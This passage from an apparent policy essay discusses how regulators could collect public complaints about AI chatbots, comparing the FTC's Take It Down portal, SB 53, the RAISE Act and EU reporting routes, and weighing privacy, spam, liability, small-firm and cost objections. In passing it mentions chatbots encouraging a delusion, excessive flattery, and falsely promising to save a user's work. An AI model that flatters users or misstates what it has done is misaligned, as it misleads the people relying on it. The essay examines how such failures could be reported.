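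#### A portal built for one harm

In May 2026, the FTC announced that it had begun enforcing the Take It Down Act and had opened a website for complaints under it (FTC, 2026). The law gives platforms 48 hours from a request to remove intimate images shared without the subject's consent, whether the images are real photos or deepfakes made with AI.

The short form has questions about the platform, where the image is, and what happened when the person tried to have it removed, as an FTC video explains. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform. Personal details are optional, and people can file for someone else, download a copy, and find out where else to get help. The FTC also accepts reports that a platform's removal process is missing or broken. A company that violates the law may face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review.

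This design avoids several problems that chatbot complaints create. The victim has already told the company, the web address identifies the evidence, and staff can check whether 48 hours have passed without having to decide what caused the harm. There is no equivalent deadline for a chatbot that encourages a delusion. The portal would not accept a complaint about such a chatbot, because it covers only a platform's failure to act on images.

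| Channel | Who reports | What it covers | The Utah mother's complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 portal | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | Outside the definition |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | The same incidents | Outside the definition |
| EU Article 73 | Companies with high-risk systems | Serious incidents | No route for her to report |
| EU Article 85 | People affected by a suspected breach | Breaches of the AI Act | Only if the chatbot broke a rule |
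| OECD framework | Whoever an adopting agency allows | Harm involving AI | Might fit, but has no recipient |
| Take It Down portal | Victims and people helping them | Failure to remove intimate images | Outside its scope |
| FTC's general form | Anyone | Fraud and bad business practices | Accepted, with no suitable category |

An American with an ordinary complaint about a chatbot's behavior would therefore still do best to use the FTC's general form, despite its weaknesses.

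### Narrow or broad criteria?

Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms. Developers would then know what to report, and their reports would be easier to compare. Systems in other fields have sometimes used criteria so broad that the important reports got lost. Agencies would review the results regularly and widen the criteria when they found a gap. California legislators, for example, have amended the state's data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information.

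Agreeing on even a narrow definition can take years. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

Sidhu and colleagues leave open how broad the reporting criteria should be. They acknowledge that broad criteria mean more work for companies and for the officials who read the reports, but they also cite researchers who want companies to report every incident, however minor, as well as near misses. Some harms look trivial individually but serious in total. A chatbot's false promise to save someone's work might not meet any sensible severity threshold, yet similar complaints about three companies' products revealed a failure worth investigating.

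Reporting criteria should probably differ for companies and the public. A company that faces fines for failing to report needs a short, precise list of what to report. Members of the public should be able to report anything, because an agency can sort complaints after they arrive but can't learn from complaints that people never send. Bommasani and colleagues' mix of mandatory and voluntary reports allows for this.

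A short list would leave out failures that its writers hadn't foreseen, so developers wouldn't forward complaints about them. Excessive flattery, for example, might not have been on a list written before April 2025. Developers could therefore also forward a random sample of their other complaints. If a new kind of failure caused 60 complaints a week, a 10 percent sample would include about six a week, enough for an attentive reader to notice within a few weeks.

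### Objections

#### Private conversations

Conversation identifiers and consent protect the person who complains, but a chat may also contain details about friends, patients or coworkers who never consented. Removing names may not be enough, because researchers have shown that sensitive information can often be recovered from supposedly anonymous data. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between explaining incidents and protecting privacy, since the records that best explain an incident are also the most revealing.

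The conflict is greatest when a relative files the complaint. The Utah mother could describe what she had seen, but she had no right to hand over her son's conversations. The agency would need his permission or a legal order to see them. Some investigations would fail as a result, but that is acceptable because the requirement keeps relatives from opening each other's chats.

Agencies can reduce the risk by deleting transcripts once a case closes but keeping the fixed fields and the redacted narrative. Deleting everything after five years, as the FTC generally does, would destroy the history analysts need.

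#### Floods of reports

An easy complaint form could attract the kind of copied and machine-written complaints that overwhelmed the CFPB. A complaint button in every chatbot would make the problem worse, because someone could write a program to submit complaints through it automatically.

Conversation identifiers would also help here, because the developer could confirm that a conversation took place. It would then be easy to set aside 1,000 copied complaints that cited no real conversation. People could still provoke a chatbot into bad behavior and then complain about it, but the log would show what they had typed, and a chatbot that is easily provoked may be worth knowing about. The agency should keep reports without an identifier as weaker evidence, or it would lose most reports from relatives.

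#### Legal exposure

Companies may fear that every complaint they forward will be used against them in a lawsuit. Some might respond by discouraging written complaints or describing them vaguely, as car manufacturers did when they called a fire a "strange odor."

Aviation offers a partial solution. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration, so people can report safety problems without going directly to their regulator. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that safe harbors, which give people who report problems some legal protection, could increase reporting.

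A safe harbor for AI companies that forward complaints should be narrow. The law could provide that forwarding a complaint is not an admission of fault, and bar plaintiffs from using the act of forwarding as evidence. It should not protect the company from liability for the harm itself, or it would reward companies for reporting injuries they could have prevented. Companies should also face a penalty for staying silent. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million.

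#### Small firms

A company with five employees can't run a complaints department like OpenAI's. Regulators often exempt small firms from paperwork. For example, Bommasani and colleagues mention a federal rule that excuses businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some records of workplace injuries. They also argue that reporting is relatively cheap, because a company bears the cost only when something goes wrong and much of the information already exists.

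Company size is a poor guide to danger, however, because a tiny company can build a companion app on someone else's model and attract a million lonely teenagers. SB 53's reporting duty would generally miss such a company because it applies to developers of frontier models. A threshold based on the number of users would suit a complaint channel better than one based on revenue or computing power. Firms below that threshold could forward only complaints that allege death or serious injury, while the public could still report problems with any product.

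#### Agencies without staff

Cost is the hardest objection to answer. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyberattack reports will cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be far larger, but an agency needs money to hire staff before those benefits arrive.

A new channel could do harm if nobody read it, because people would believe they had warned the government and companies could say they had met their obligations.

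Legislators could limit the cost by starting with one type of product, such as general-purpose chatbots, and a few serious harms. They could also charge large developers a fee based on their number of users, so that the budget grows with the workload. Before adding products, the agency should have to publish how many complaints it has received, how many its staff have read and how long the oldest unread one has been waiting.
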